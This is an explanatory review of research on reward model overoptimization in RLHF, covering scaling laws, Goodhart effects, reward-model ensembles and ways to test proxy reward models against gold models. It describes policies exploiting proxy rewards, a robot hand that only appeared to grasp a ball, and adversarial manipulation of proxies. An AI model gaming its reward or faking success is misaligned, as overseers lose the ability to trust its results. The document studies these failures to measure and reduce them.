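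Although n increased sixtyfold in the test, d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2. The endpoint of 10 nats is still relevant because, according to OpenAI, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective started to decline. The researchers also fitted the PPO formula to low divergences and checked it at higher ones, but this was not an equivalent test because they had already seen data from the whole range when they chose the formula.

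### Proxy size and number of labels

With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training labels, larger proxies did better under both methods. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. For PPO, one value of α fitted all the proxies, and only β fell as they grew. Under PPO, the gold score therefore rises at about the same initial rate per unit of d for every proxy, but it keeps rising for longer with a larger one. A developer who has measured a few small proxies can use these trends to estimate the peak gold score of a larger one before training it.

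More labels also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size stayed close to chance, which is a validation loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). Repeating the same comparisons barely lowered the loss, from 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 to 0.684 after four. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of training steps as those four passes, gave a loss of 0.655.

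Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer labels to pass the 2,000-label threshold. Gao and colleagues noted that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be an artefact of their set-up. Treating 2,000 as a general minimum would therefore be unwise.

A proxy can reach a given validation loss by being large or by training on many labels. Gao and colleagues guessed that two proxies with equal loss would be equally robust to optimization, however they reached it. They plotted validation loss against the gold score after best-of-1,000 selection for many combinations of size and label count, and described the result as "some weak evidence" for the guess. If the guess held generally, a developer could compare proxies by their loss on held-out pairs, without running the optimization. But the test conditions were favourable, because all the proxies had the same architecture and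 learned from the same gold model's labels on responses from the same kind of policy. Proxies from different developers, trained on different data, could have equal losses and quite different weaknesses.

### Policy size

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit a proxy's loopholes much sooner than a smaller one. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, first with a 12-million-parameter proxy and then with a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

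They offered one tentative explanation. Training with a KL penalty is mathematically similar to Bayesian updating, with the initial policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A larger policy may simply be a better prior, without putting extra pressure on the reward model. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were far weaker than current ones.

### PPO, best-of-n and the KL penalty

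PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and it reached a higher divergence before the gold score fell. Best-of-n always selects from the initial policy's responses, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO starts each step from the policy produced by the previous one, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

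Some of that movement is unrelated to reward. If PPO happens to produce a policy that always uses British spelling, the divergence grows, but both scores may stay the same. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence measures the amount of optimization well within one method but poorly across methods. A safe limit in nats for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for PPO.

Plotting gold score against proxy score made PPO and best-of-n look much more alike. PPO began with a wider gap between the two scores but eventually reached a higher gold score.

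The KL penalty did not help against overoptimization. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at each divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to PPO's settings, most of which they had left at their defaults. PPO also limits how far the policy moves in each update, and for reasons they could not explain, this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

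### Regressional Goodhart and the falling gold score

Gao and colleagues borrow the term regressional Goodhart for the case from the previous section where the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z. If X and Z are normal and both average zero, the expected gold score of a response with proxy score p is

p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction is the slope of the regression line of gold on proxy. If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, the fraction is 0.75, and a response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1.5. The proxy overstates the gain by a third, but a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues show that this also holds approximately for noise of any shape that stays within narrow bounds.

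This kind of noise therefore can't explain why the gold score fell in the experiments. Either the noise has a different distribution or the proxy's errors depend on the kind of response.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out how other noise distributions would affect true quality. If the noise is independent and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, and true quality has no upper limit, stronger optimization raises true quality without limit. If the noise has heavier tails than the quality, an extremely high proxy score almost always comes from a huge error, and the expected quality of such responses falls back to the initial average. Heavy-tailed noise could therefore make true quality rise and then fall as optimization gets stronger.

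Noise that is independent of quality could not take the gold score below its starting point, though, because a better response would always have a better chance of selection. Selected responses would therefore be at least as good on average as unselected ones. The best-of-n formula, however, falls below zero once d exceeds α/β. If real gold scores also fall below zero, the errors must depend on the response.

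Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. They then searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the Llama model, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. OpenAI used different reward models, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. Still, the result makes rare, huge random errors a less likely cause of the fall.

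Gao and colleagues favour an explanation called extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship that held in the training data breaks down at the extremes. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimization produces answers far longer than any in that data. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to such failures. If they are right, β falls with proxy size because larger reward models are more robust on unfamiliar responses. This fits the data, but no experiment in the paper separates the two effects, and the formulas would fit equally well if both contributed to each term.

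"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also describes adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. The researchers did not expect to see this because their models were too weak, and they warned that the fitted curves might break down for models capable of it.

### What the gold model leaves out

The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and its labels, but it can't measure the gap between the labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation. Labellers sometimes choose something that only looks right. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. The riddle about holes and water shows a similar problem in the gold model, which scored the wrong answer, the pothole definition, at 0.55 and the right answer, "A sponge", at 0.48. The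 experiment therefore recorded an improvement when the proxy switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

Reward models also tend to make the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues say their results might not carry over to human labels, partly because reward models are substantially correlated with each other. Their gold model and proxies shared an architecture and a family of pretrained models, and the experiment can't detect an error that both make.

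For this reason, the 2023 ICML version of the paper adds that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues expect the underestimate to get worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, and the smallest had one two-thousandth. Part of the improvement with size, their main result, may therefore reflect greater similarity to the gold model, which need not mean greater agreement with people. This objection applies less to the trend among the smaller proxies.

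### Later extensions

The design is now widely used outside OpenAI. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses it to test groups of proxies instead of single ones, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* applies it to reward models that write out their verdicts. Other papers address questions the 2022 experiment left open.

In the 2022 experiment, the curve's coefficients α and β followed no clean trend with the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues found that the peak gold score grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They argue that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a policy can't reliably pick a response better than the best of those. For normal scores, the best of 2M responses is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. They increased M from 600 to 300,000, and for their smallest proxy this formula explained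 99.2% of the variance in peak gold scores. A formula proportional to √M explained 80%, but one proportional to log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the best two. In their theory, the useful KL divergence grows with log M, so doubling the number of labels justifies only about 0.7 nats more optimization.

Gao and colleagues analysed repeated rounds of RLHF only on paper. In each round, developers collect new labels on the current policy's responses, train a new proxy and continue optimizing. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with the same α and β every time. Adding up the gains gives

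R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 6, a single round goes past the peak of the curve and gains 1.70. Three rounds of distance 2 each stay on the rising part of the curve and gain 4.34 in total.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 70 and 160 million and a policy of 410 million. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds. The best results came from training each proxy on all the labels so far and restarting the policy from its original state. Continuing from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes, gave the worst results. That policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues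 attribute this to its responses becoming less varied after prolonged training. The formula also assumes that every round is as productive as the first, which looks too optimistic.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether the same curves appear without a separate reward model. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC. Instead of gold scores, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to the dataset's own. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and when the constraint on KL divergence was weak, it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The 2022 formula for PPO fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic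 in d, the square root of the KL divergence, did about as well as the PPO formula. It has the same shape as the 2022 best-of-n formula, so the results do not show which of the two 2022 formulas fits better.

Rafailov and colleagues also found evidence against using validation accuracy to predict the outcome. A policy trained with DPO implicitly scores a response by how much more likely it has become than it was under the initial policy. Among policies of the same size, they found no discernible relationship between the accuracy of these scores on preference pairs and the policy's win rate.

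## Comparing ways of training reward models by their gold scores

After 2022, the gold-model design became a routine way to test new methods of training reward models. Researchers train one proxy with the new method and one with the old, run best-of-N with each, and prefer the method whose selected responses get the higher gold score. Best-of-N keeps the compute low because both proxies can choose from the same responses. The gold model scores each response once, so testing another proxy only requires scoring the same responses with it.

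### Ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues used the design to test ensembles, which are groups of reward models whose scores for each response are combined. The gold model was a public 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. The gold model labelled two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. In a second version of the data, Coste and colleagues made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate the rate at which human labellers disagree.

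Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same labels. They differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Three rules turned the members' scores R₁ to R₅ into one:

Mean: the average of the scores

Worst case: the lowest score

Uncertainty-weighted: the average minus λ times the variance of the scores

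The constant λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Here are two responses with invented scores:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.7 |

One member badly overrates B. The mean rule selects B anyway, while the other two rules select A.

Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n on 1,000 prompts with n up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Ensembles of the 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules did not lead to overoptimization, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy.

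Those percentages are hard to interpret because reward scores have no natural zero. Win rates from the same runs look more modest. The gold model scored the ensemble's pick higher than a single model's pick on 55% to 57% of prompts with clean labels, and on about 58% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, the three rules were within half a percentage point of each other, so the final win rates give little reason to choose between them. The win rate over a single model was higher with the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, at 71% to 74%.

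Under PPO, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final score considerably.

Validation losses differed among the five 44-million-parameter proxies but did not predict which would overoptimize. The proxy with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. This counts against the guess from the 2022 experiment that proxies with equal loss are equally robust, although the differences in loss were minor.

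The paper's sample responses show that a policy with a higher average gold score can still make factual errors. One prompt was a question about the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained with PPO on a single reward model repeated itself at length. The policy trained with the uncertainty-weighted rule gave a tidier answer, but one that placed Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south.

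### Errors that all members share

None of the three rules helps if all the members make the same mistake. If all five gave a bad response a score of 3, every rule would select it over response A.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how often this happens. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. For two of their tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing helpful dialogues, they fine-tuned on human preferences and scored the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences.

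The 25 reward models of each size had similar accuracy on held-out pairs of summaries, the usual test, but they often selected different responses. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. In best-of-64, two models from the same pretraining run chose the same response on 43% of prompts, and two from different runs did so on only 26%.

Shared pretraining also inflated the scores that reward models gave to each other's selections. In the same test, the selected summary scored 2.21 points above an average one under the model used to select it, 1.96 points above under other models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points above under models from other runs. A gold model that shares its pretraining with the proxy may overstate the gain in the same way.

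Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble, like those of Coste and colleagues, all start from the same pretrained model, while each member of a pretraining ensemble starts from a different one. In best-of-64 tests on summaries, the larger T5 model rated the selected summary above one from the initial policy on 85.3% of prompts when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with a pretraining ensemble.

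The difference was greater under PPO with a weak KL penalty. These are the gold scores for helpful dialogue with the smallest reward models, using the mean rule:

| Reward model | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretraining ensemble | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Halving the penalty lets the policy move further, and the gold score fell in all three cases. It fell least with the pretraining ensemble.

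A standard formula explains why diversity matters more than numbers. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation c, the error of the average of k members has variance

σ² × (c + (1 − c)/k)

With c = 0.6, five members reduce the variance to 0.68σ², and no number of members can reduce it below 0.6σ². With c = 0.2, five members reduce it to 0.36σ². *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result, that as an ensemble grows, the optimized policy converges to the one that is best for the members' average reward. Any bias in that average therefore remains in the policy.

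Even the pretraining ensembles had such biases. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After PPO, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. On a third task, where the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles signal uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but not for responses far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

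Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles mitigate reward hacking without eliminating it, whereas Coste and colleagues found that conservative ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n. Unlike Eisenstein and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used labels from the gold model, so their tests could not reveal a bias in the gold model as a fault. They also ran most PPO training for 3,000 steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000, roughly to convergence. Coste and colleagues extended one experiment to 10,000 steps, and the ensembles' scores held up.

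Worst-case rules are also complicated by Bradley-Terry training, which leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. If one ensemble member's constant is very low, that member always gives the lowest score, and the ensemble behaves like a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

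### A correction to the Bradley-Terry loss

By 2024 the best-of-N comparison was a standard part of papers on reward-model training. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) proposed training a reward model to keep its ability to generate text while it learns to score. They compared this method with the ordinary loss and with an ensemble of three reward models, and used best-of-N and PPO to test it for overoptimization. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback, a large collection of response pairs from several public datasets.

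Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, reused that gold model to test a change to the Bradley-Terry loss. A reward model first converts a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its representation h, and the scoring layer takes a weighted sum of them. Suppose the model gives probability P to the labeller's actual choice. The size of the training step for the scoring layer's weights is then proportional to

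(1 − P) × (distance between the two responses' representations)

The first factor is the prediction error, which should determine the step. The second depends on the distance between the model's representations of the two responses. If the model gives both responses the same score, P is 0.5, so the step is 5 at a distance of 10 but only 0.5 at a distance of 1, although the prediction error is the same.

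Close pairs can contain the distinctions that matter most. In one example from the paper, a correct program for finding a number's largest prime factor checks whether j is prime, and a faulty version differs by one letter, checking n instead. The standard reward model scored the faulty program higher, but the corrected model ordered the pair correctly.

The correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by μ divided by the distance, where μ is a running average of distances over recent training batches. If μ is 5, the two steps above both become 2.5. For the rest of the network, only an upper limit on the step can be derived, and that limit also grows with distance. Measurements support using distance as a stand-in there. Its correlation with the full quantity it replaces was 0.93 for a Gemma model and rose from 0.68 to 0.93 early in training for a Llama model.

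For the best-of-N test, Xie and colleagues trained Gemma proxies with 2 billion parameters on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The proxies chose among 1 to 402 responses, a KL divergence of 0 to 5 nats, on 1,000 held-out prompts. Proxies trained with NormBT chose responses with higher gold scores than proxies trained with the standard loss or three variants of it did. Adding NormBT's correction to each variant also helped, most of all with label smoothing, which replaces target probabilities of 0 and 1 with less extreme ones.

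### When gold model and proxies share data

The gold model in this test was trained on the whole Unified-Feedback dataset, including the 80,000 pairs used to train the proxies. Yang and colleagues drew 400,000 pairs from the dataset for another experiment, so the proxies were trained on at most a fifth of it. The best-of-N test therefore measures how well a small model trained on a sample of the data reproduces the choices of a larger model trained on all of it. This is a useful measure, on new responses, of how efficiently a loss uses its data.

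Comparing gold scores can't show whether the dataset's preferences are good. Both proxies share the data with the gold model, so the sharing does not automatically favour either. Sharing becomes a problem if one method learns the dataset's quirks more thoroughly than the other.

Suppose true quality q, a quirk b in the dataset's labels and a random error e are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. The gold model has learned q + b. Under joint normality, the share of the possible best-of-N gain that a proxy captures equals its correlation with the target, which gives these results:

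| Proxy's score | Share of possible gold gain | Share of possible gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| q + b + e | 82% | 58% |
| q + e | 50% | 71% |

The gold model ranks the proxy with the quirk first, but the other proxy selects better responses.

The NormBT paper's results on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs with a known better response, are evidence that the choice of dataset matters this much. On difficult chat pairs, Gemma with the standard loss ordered 40% correctly after training on Unified-Feedback, which is worse than guessing, and 73% after training on 80,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset. Using NormBT instead changed each figure by less than one percentage point. Skywork's data may simply resemble the benchmark more. But if training on Unified-Feedback does introduce a systematic error, the gold scores may not show it.

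Benchmarks with their own labels are therefore a valuable second check, and NormBT scored higher than the standard loss on three of them. The average on RewardBench was 73.6%, up from 72.3%. Almost all of the gain came from reasoning pairs, where the score rose from 75.4% to 80.7%. In a repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 training pairs, the reasoning gain averaged 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.1. On RewardBench 2 the average rose from 30.1% to 34.2%, and on the benchmark by Frick and colleagues it rose from 50.8% to 51.3%. These results are better evidence than the gold scores that NormBT helps with fine distinctions, because an average over 1,000 prompts does not show where the improvement lies.

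The gold model also did poorly when it was itself evaluated. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tested it among 19 reward models on long research reports, and the gold model's highest accuracy on any measure was 60.5%. Judging such reports differs from judging chat responses, so this result is only weak evidence about the NormBT test.

### Changing the gold model

If a method's advantage is real, it should survive a change of gold model. How likely that is depends partly on how closely reward models agree with each other. Ichihara and colleagues give one indication in their average Spearman correlations with Eurus-RM-7B, some of which appeared in an earlier table. This is the full set:

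| Proxy | AlpacaFarm | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| SHP-Large | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| SHP-XL | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| PairRM | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

RM-Mistral-7B agrees with the gold model far more than the others do. It is the largest of the five, so it may agree more because it is the best. But it and Eurus-RM-7B are both built on the language model Mistral 7B, and the T5 experiments suggest that shared pretraining alone raises agreement.

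Suppose a researcher replaced Eurus-RM-7B with RM-Mistral-7B as the gold model for helpfulness. If a proxy's correlation with the old gold model is r, and the two gold models' correlation is c, the proxy's correlation with the new one must lie between

rc − √((1 − r²)(1 − c²)) and rc + √((1 − r²)(1 − c²))

With c = 0.75, the range is −0.32 to 0.90 for OASST and −0.20 to 0.95 for SHP-XL. The ranges overlap almost completely, so SHP-XL's lead over OASST could easily reverse. The two gold models would need a correlation of about 0.998 to guarantee that SHP-XL stays ahead.

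That is the worst case. If the proxies' errors are unrelated to the differences between the gold models, each proxy's new correlation is rc. This gives 0.29 for OASST and 0.38 for SHP-XL, so their order stays the same. The order can reverse only if one proxy shares something with one of the gold models, such as training data or pretraining.

Ichihara and colleagues used only one gold model, so their experiment contains no such reversal, but it does show a method's advantage reversing when the proxy changes. They compared best-of-128 with a method that ignores the reward model and picks the response most similar to all the others. On harmlessness prompts, the similarity method won 57% of comparisons when best-of-128 used SHP-Large as the proxy, but only 15% when it used RM-Mistral-7B. They also tested a version of best-of-N that adds a bonus for longer responses, which won 50.1% to 52.0% of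 comparisons with ordinary best-of-N on AlpacaFarm. An advantage that small could disappear under a gold model that rewards length less.

Eisenstein and colleagues' larger T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so they also compared responses using PaLM-2, a Google language model not trained on that data. Both kinds of ensemble still beat single reward models. Pretraining ensembles still beat fine-tuning ensembles in best-of-64 on summaries, but in best-of-32 on helpfulness the difference was not statistically significant. The two judges ranked the methods similarly, but PaLM-2's comparisons showed more overoptimization under PPO, which the T5 judge had understated.

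*CroissantMiner* (2026) did find a reversal in a different field, when it compared systems that extract information about datasets from research papers. It used two sets of reference answers, each developed from a different model's output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.824 against the set developed from its own output and 0.634 against the set developed from GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 scored 0.930 against its own set and 0.673 against the other, so each model beat the other on its own set. The remaining systems kept nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings, although the comparison covered only ten papers.

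## Tests of whether agreement with a gold model predicts the optimized policy

Earlier experiments gave conflicting hints about whether a proxy's agreement with a gold model predicts how the optimized policy turns out. Proxies with lower validation loss tended to do better at best-of-1,000 selection in the 2022 OpenAI experiment, but validation loss did not predict which proxies would overoptimize in the ensemble experiments of Coste and colleagues. A proper test needs many proxies, with a measure of agreement and an optimization result for each.

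### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

Wen and colleagues built such a test from ten reward models. They trained all ten from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on the same mixture of eight public preference datasets, about 112,000 pairs in total. The only planned difference was the share of pairs, chosen at random, whose labels they flipped so that the worse response counted as the better one.

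Each of the ten models then served as the gold model for the other nine, which gives 90 combinations of gold model and proxy. The outcome for each combination is the normalised drop ratio (NDR), the gain from optimizing the proxy as a share of the gain from optimizing the gold model.

Rotating the gold role saves a great deal of compute, because Wen and colleagues needed only ten PPO runs, one for each reward model. When model 3 is gold and model 7 is the proxy, the NDR is computed from model 3's scores for two existing policies, one trained on model 7 and the other on model 3. For best-of-n, they sampled 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 prompts from RewardBench and scored them with all ten reward models, for a total of about 35 million scores. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, as in most of the 2022 runs.

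The first measure of agreement was accuracy, meaning how often the proxy and the gold model preferred the same response in RewardBench's own response pairs. The Spearman correlation between this accuracy and the NDR was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. The Pearson correlations were 0.752 and 0.640, and their squares suggest that accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variation in the best-of-n results and 41% in the PPO results.

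A developer usually wants to pick one reward model, so Wen and colleagues also checked how the most accurate proxy ranked by NDR. They averaged 1 divided by its rank, which gave 0.633 for best-of-n and 0.517 for PPO. Picking one of the nine proxies at random would give about 0.31, and ranking second every time would give 0.5. Choosing by accuracy is therefore much better than choosing at random, but it often misses the best proxy.

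They expected best-of-n to be easier to predict than PPO because it is more local and stable, whereas PPO produces new responses that may not resemble those in a test set made beforehand.

Proxies with similar accuracy could still have quite different NDRs. Part of this scatter arises because accuracy is symmetric and the NDR is not. If model 3 agrees with model 7 on 80% of pairs, then model 7 agrees with model 3 on the same 80%, but a policy trained on model 7 may score higher on model 3 than a policy trained on model 3 scores on model 7. The 90 combinations therefore have 90 outcomes but at most 45 different accuracies. Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho have the same limitation.

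### Ten measures of agreement compared

Wen and colleagues next sampled five responses per prompt and computed several measures on them. They repeated this with 64 random samples of responses. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between each measure and the NDR.

| Measure of agreement | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
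| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Chatterjee's xi | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Best-of-5 gold score, as a share of the possible gain | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| NDCG, a web-search measure that favours the top ranks | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Using five responses instead of two raised the correlation a little and made it vary much less between samples. For accuracy under best-of-n, the standard deviation fell from 0.039 to 0.015.

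The choice among measures other than calibration error hardly matters. Without ties, accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, so accuracy and tau should rank the proxies identically and have the same correlation with the NDR. In the table their correlations differ by 0.009 and 0.015, which must come from ties or from sampling. Chatterjee's xi correlates more strongly with the NDR than tau does, but the difference is only 0.012 for best-of-n and 0.002 for PPO, which is too small to justify preferring xi.

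Xi also has a property that makes it risky here. To compute it, put the n responses in order of gold score, write down the proxy's rank R for each, and add up the jumps between neighbours:

ξ = 1 − 3 Σ|Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ| / (n² − 1)

If the proxy ranks five responses perfectly, R runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The four jumps add up to 4, and xi is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. If the proxy ranks them exactly backwards, R runs 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and xi is again 0.5. The statistician Sourav Chatterjee designed the coefficient to detect whether one variable depends on another in any way, including a reversed one. It works in this experiment presumably because none of the proxies is badly reversed. A developer who used it alone could pick a reward model that scores the worst answers highest.

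The best-of-5 test predicted best-of-1,280 no better than rho did, although it selects responses in the same way. It uses only one of the five responses to each prompt, so it uses less of the data than rho. That would be justified if the proxies differed mainly at the top of their rankings, but there is no reason to expect random label flips to have that effect.

Calibration error measures how far a proxy's confidence is from its accuracy. When the gap between two scores implies 90% certainty, the proxy should be right about 90% of the time. Rescaling a proxy's scores changes its calibration error but not the responses it selects. This explains why calibration predicts best-of-n results so poorly.

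### Which responses and prompts to test on

Wen and colleagues compared reward models' accuracy on responses from the policy to be optimized, Llama 3 8B Instruct, with their accuracy on responses from three other models. For best-of-n, accuracy on Llama's responses had the lowest correlation with the NDR (0.644), and accuracy on those of Vicuna 7B, an older chat model, had the highest (0.703). For PPO, the correlation was higher for Llama (0.648) than for Vicuna (0.527). The standard deviations were 0.03 to 0.05, so some of these differences may be chance.

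For best-of-n, RewardBench's original pairs scored 0.753, higher than any measure in the table of five-response results. So the choice of pairs made more difference for best-of-n than the number of responses or the formula did.

To find out what makes a pair useful, Wen and colleagues sorted responses into bins by gold score and built test sets from different combinations of bins. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the better response came from a high bin and the worse one from the middle. That makes sense, since PPO moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, where the proxy has to tell good from average. For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive when pairs combined a middling response with a poor one. This is harder to explain, because picking the best of 1,280 responses also depends on the top of the ranking, and Wen and colleagues attribute it only to differences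 between the two algorithms.

They advise pairing a response of average rank with another at a suitable distance from it. The distance probably matters because nearly every proxy ranks a pair correctly when the gap is huge, and all of them are close to guessing when it is tiny. In both cases the proxies have similar accuracies, so accuracy is of little use for predicting the optimized policy.

The choice of test prompts also affects how well accuracy predicts the optimized policy's results. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with the NDR on mathematics, while accuracy on the four other categories had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34. Accuracy on code prompts was also the best predictor of the results on code. But matching the category isn't always best. Accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat prompts predicted the results on ordinary chat (0.682)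 better than accuracy on ordinary chat did (0.529). With PPO, matching did not help for mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.145 with the mathematics results, less than half that of accuracy on safety prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO because they all update the same policy.

In a further test, GPT-4o rephrased a growing share of the test prompts or replaced them with new prompts of the same category. Rephrasing barely harmed the best-of-n prediction, but the PPO prediction got steadily worse.

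### Spending a fixed labelling budget

A benchmark with human labels has to trade off the number of prompts against the number of responses per prompt. For a fixed total number of responses, Wen and colleagues found that using fewer prompts with more responses each generally worked better, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. They found the same with a different policy.

Equal numbers of responses can require different numbers of comparisons to label, however. Sorting five responses to the same prompt takes about seven comparisons, while five responses to different prompts can't be compared. So the researchers also held the number of comparisons fixed. Their simulated labellers sorted responses by comparing two at a time, with choice probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula after dividing the gap in gold scores by 0.5. A labeller then picks a response that scores one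 point higher 88% of the time.

With the number of comparisons held equal, using more responses per prompt still helped with best-of-n, but the benefit soon levelled off when there were few comparisons. With PPO, the extra responses gave no significant advantage. A benchmark builder who pays people for each comparison therefore has less reason to rank many responses per prompt than one who gets free labels from a gold model.

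### How much noise a given accuracy implies

If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent normal noise, as Wen and colleagues assume, the relationship between accuracy and noise has a simple closed form. With s_r as the standard deviation of the gold score and s_z as that of the noise,

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(s_r / s_z)/π

The formula can be derived by plotting two responses' difference in gold score horizontally and their difference in noise vertically, each divided by its standard deviation. These scaled differences are independent standard normal variables, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The proxy misranks the pair when, before scaling, the noise difference has the opposite sign to the gold difference and is larger in magnitude. The directions where this happens form two opposite wedges, each with an angle of π/2 − arctan(s_r/s_z). Dividing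 their total angle by 2π gives the error rate, and subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

Combining this with the regressional Goodhart formula, where the real share of a proxy gain is s_r²/(s_r² + s_z²), gives

real share = cos²(π × accuracy)

| Accuracy | Noise relative to gold score, s_z/s_r | Real share of the proxy gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.1 | 10% |
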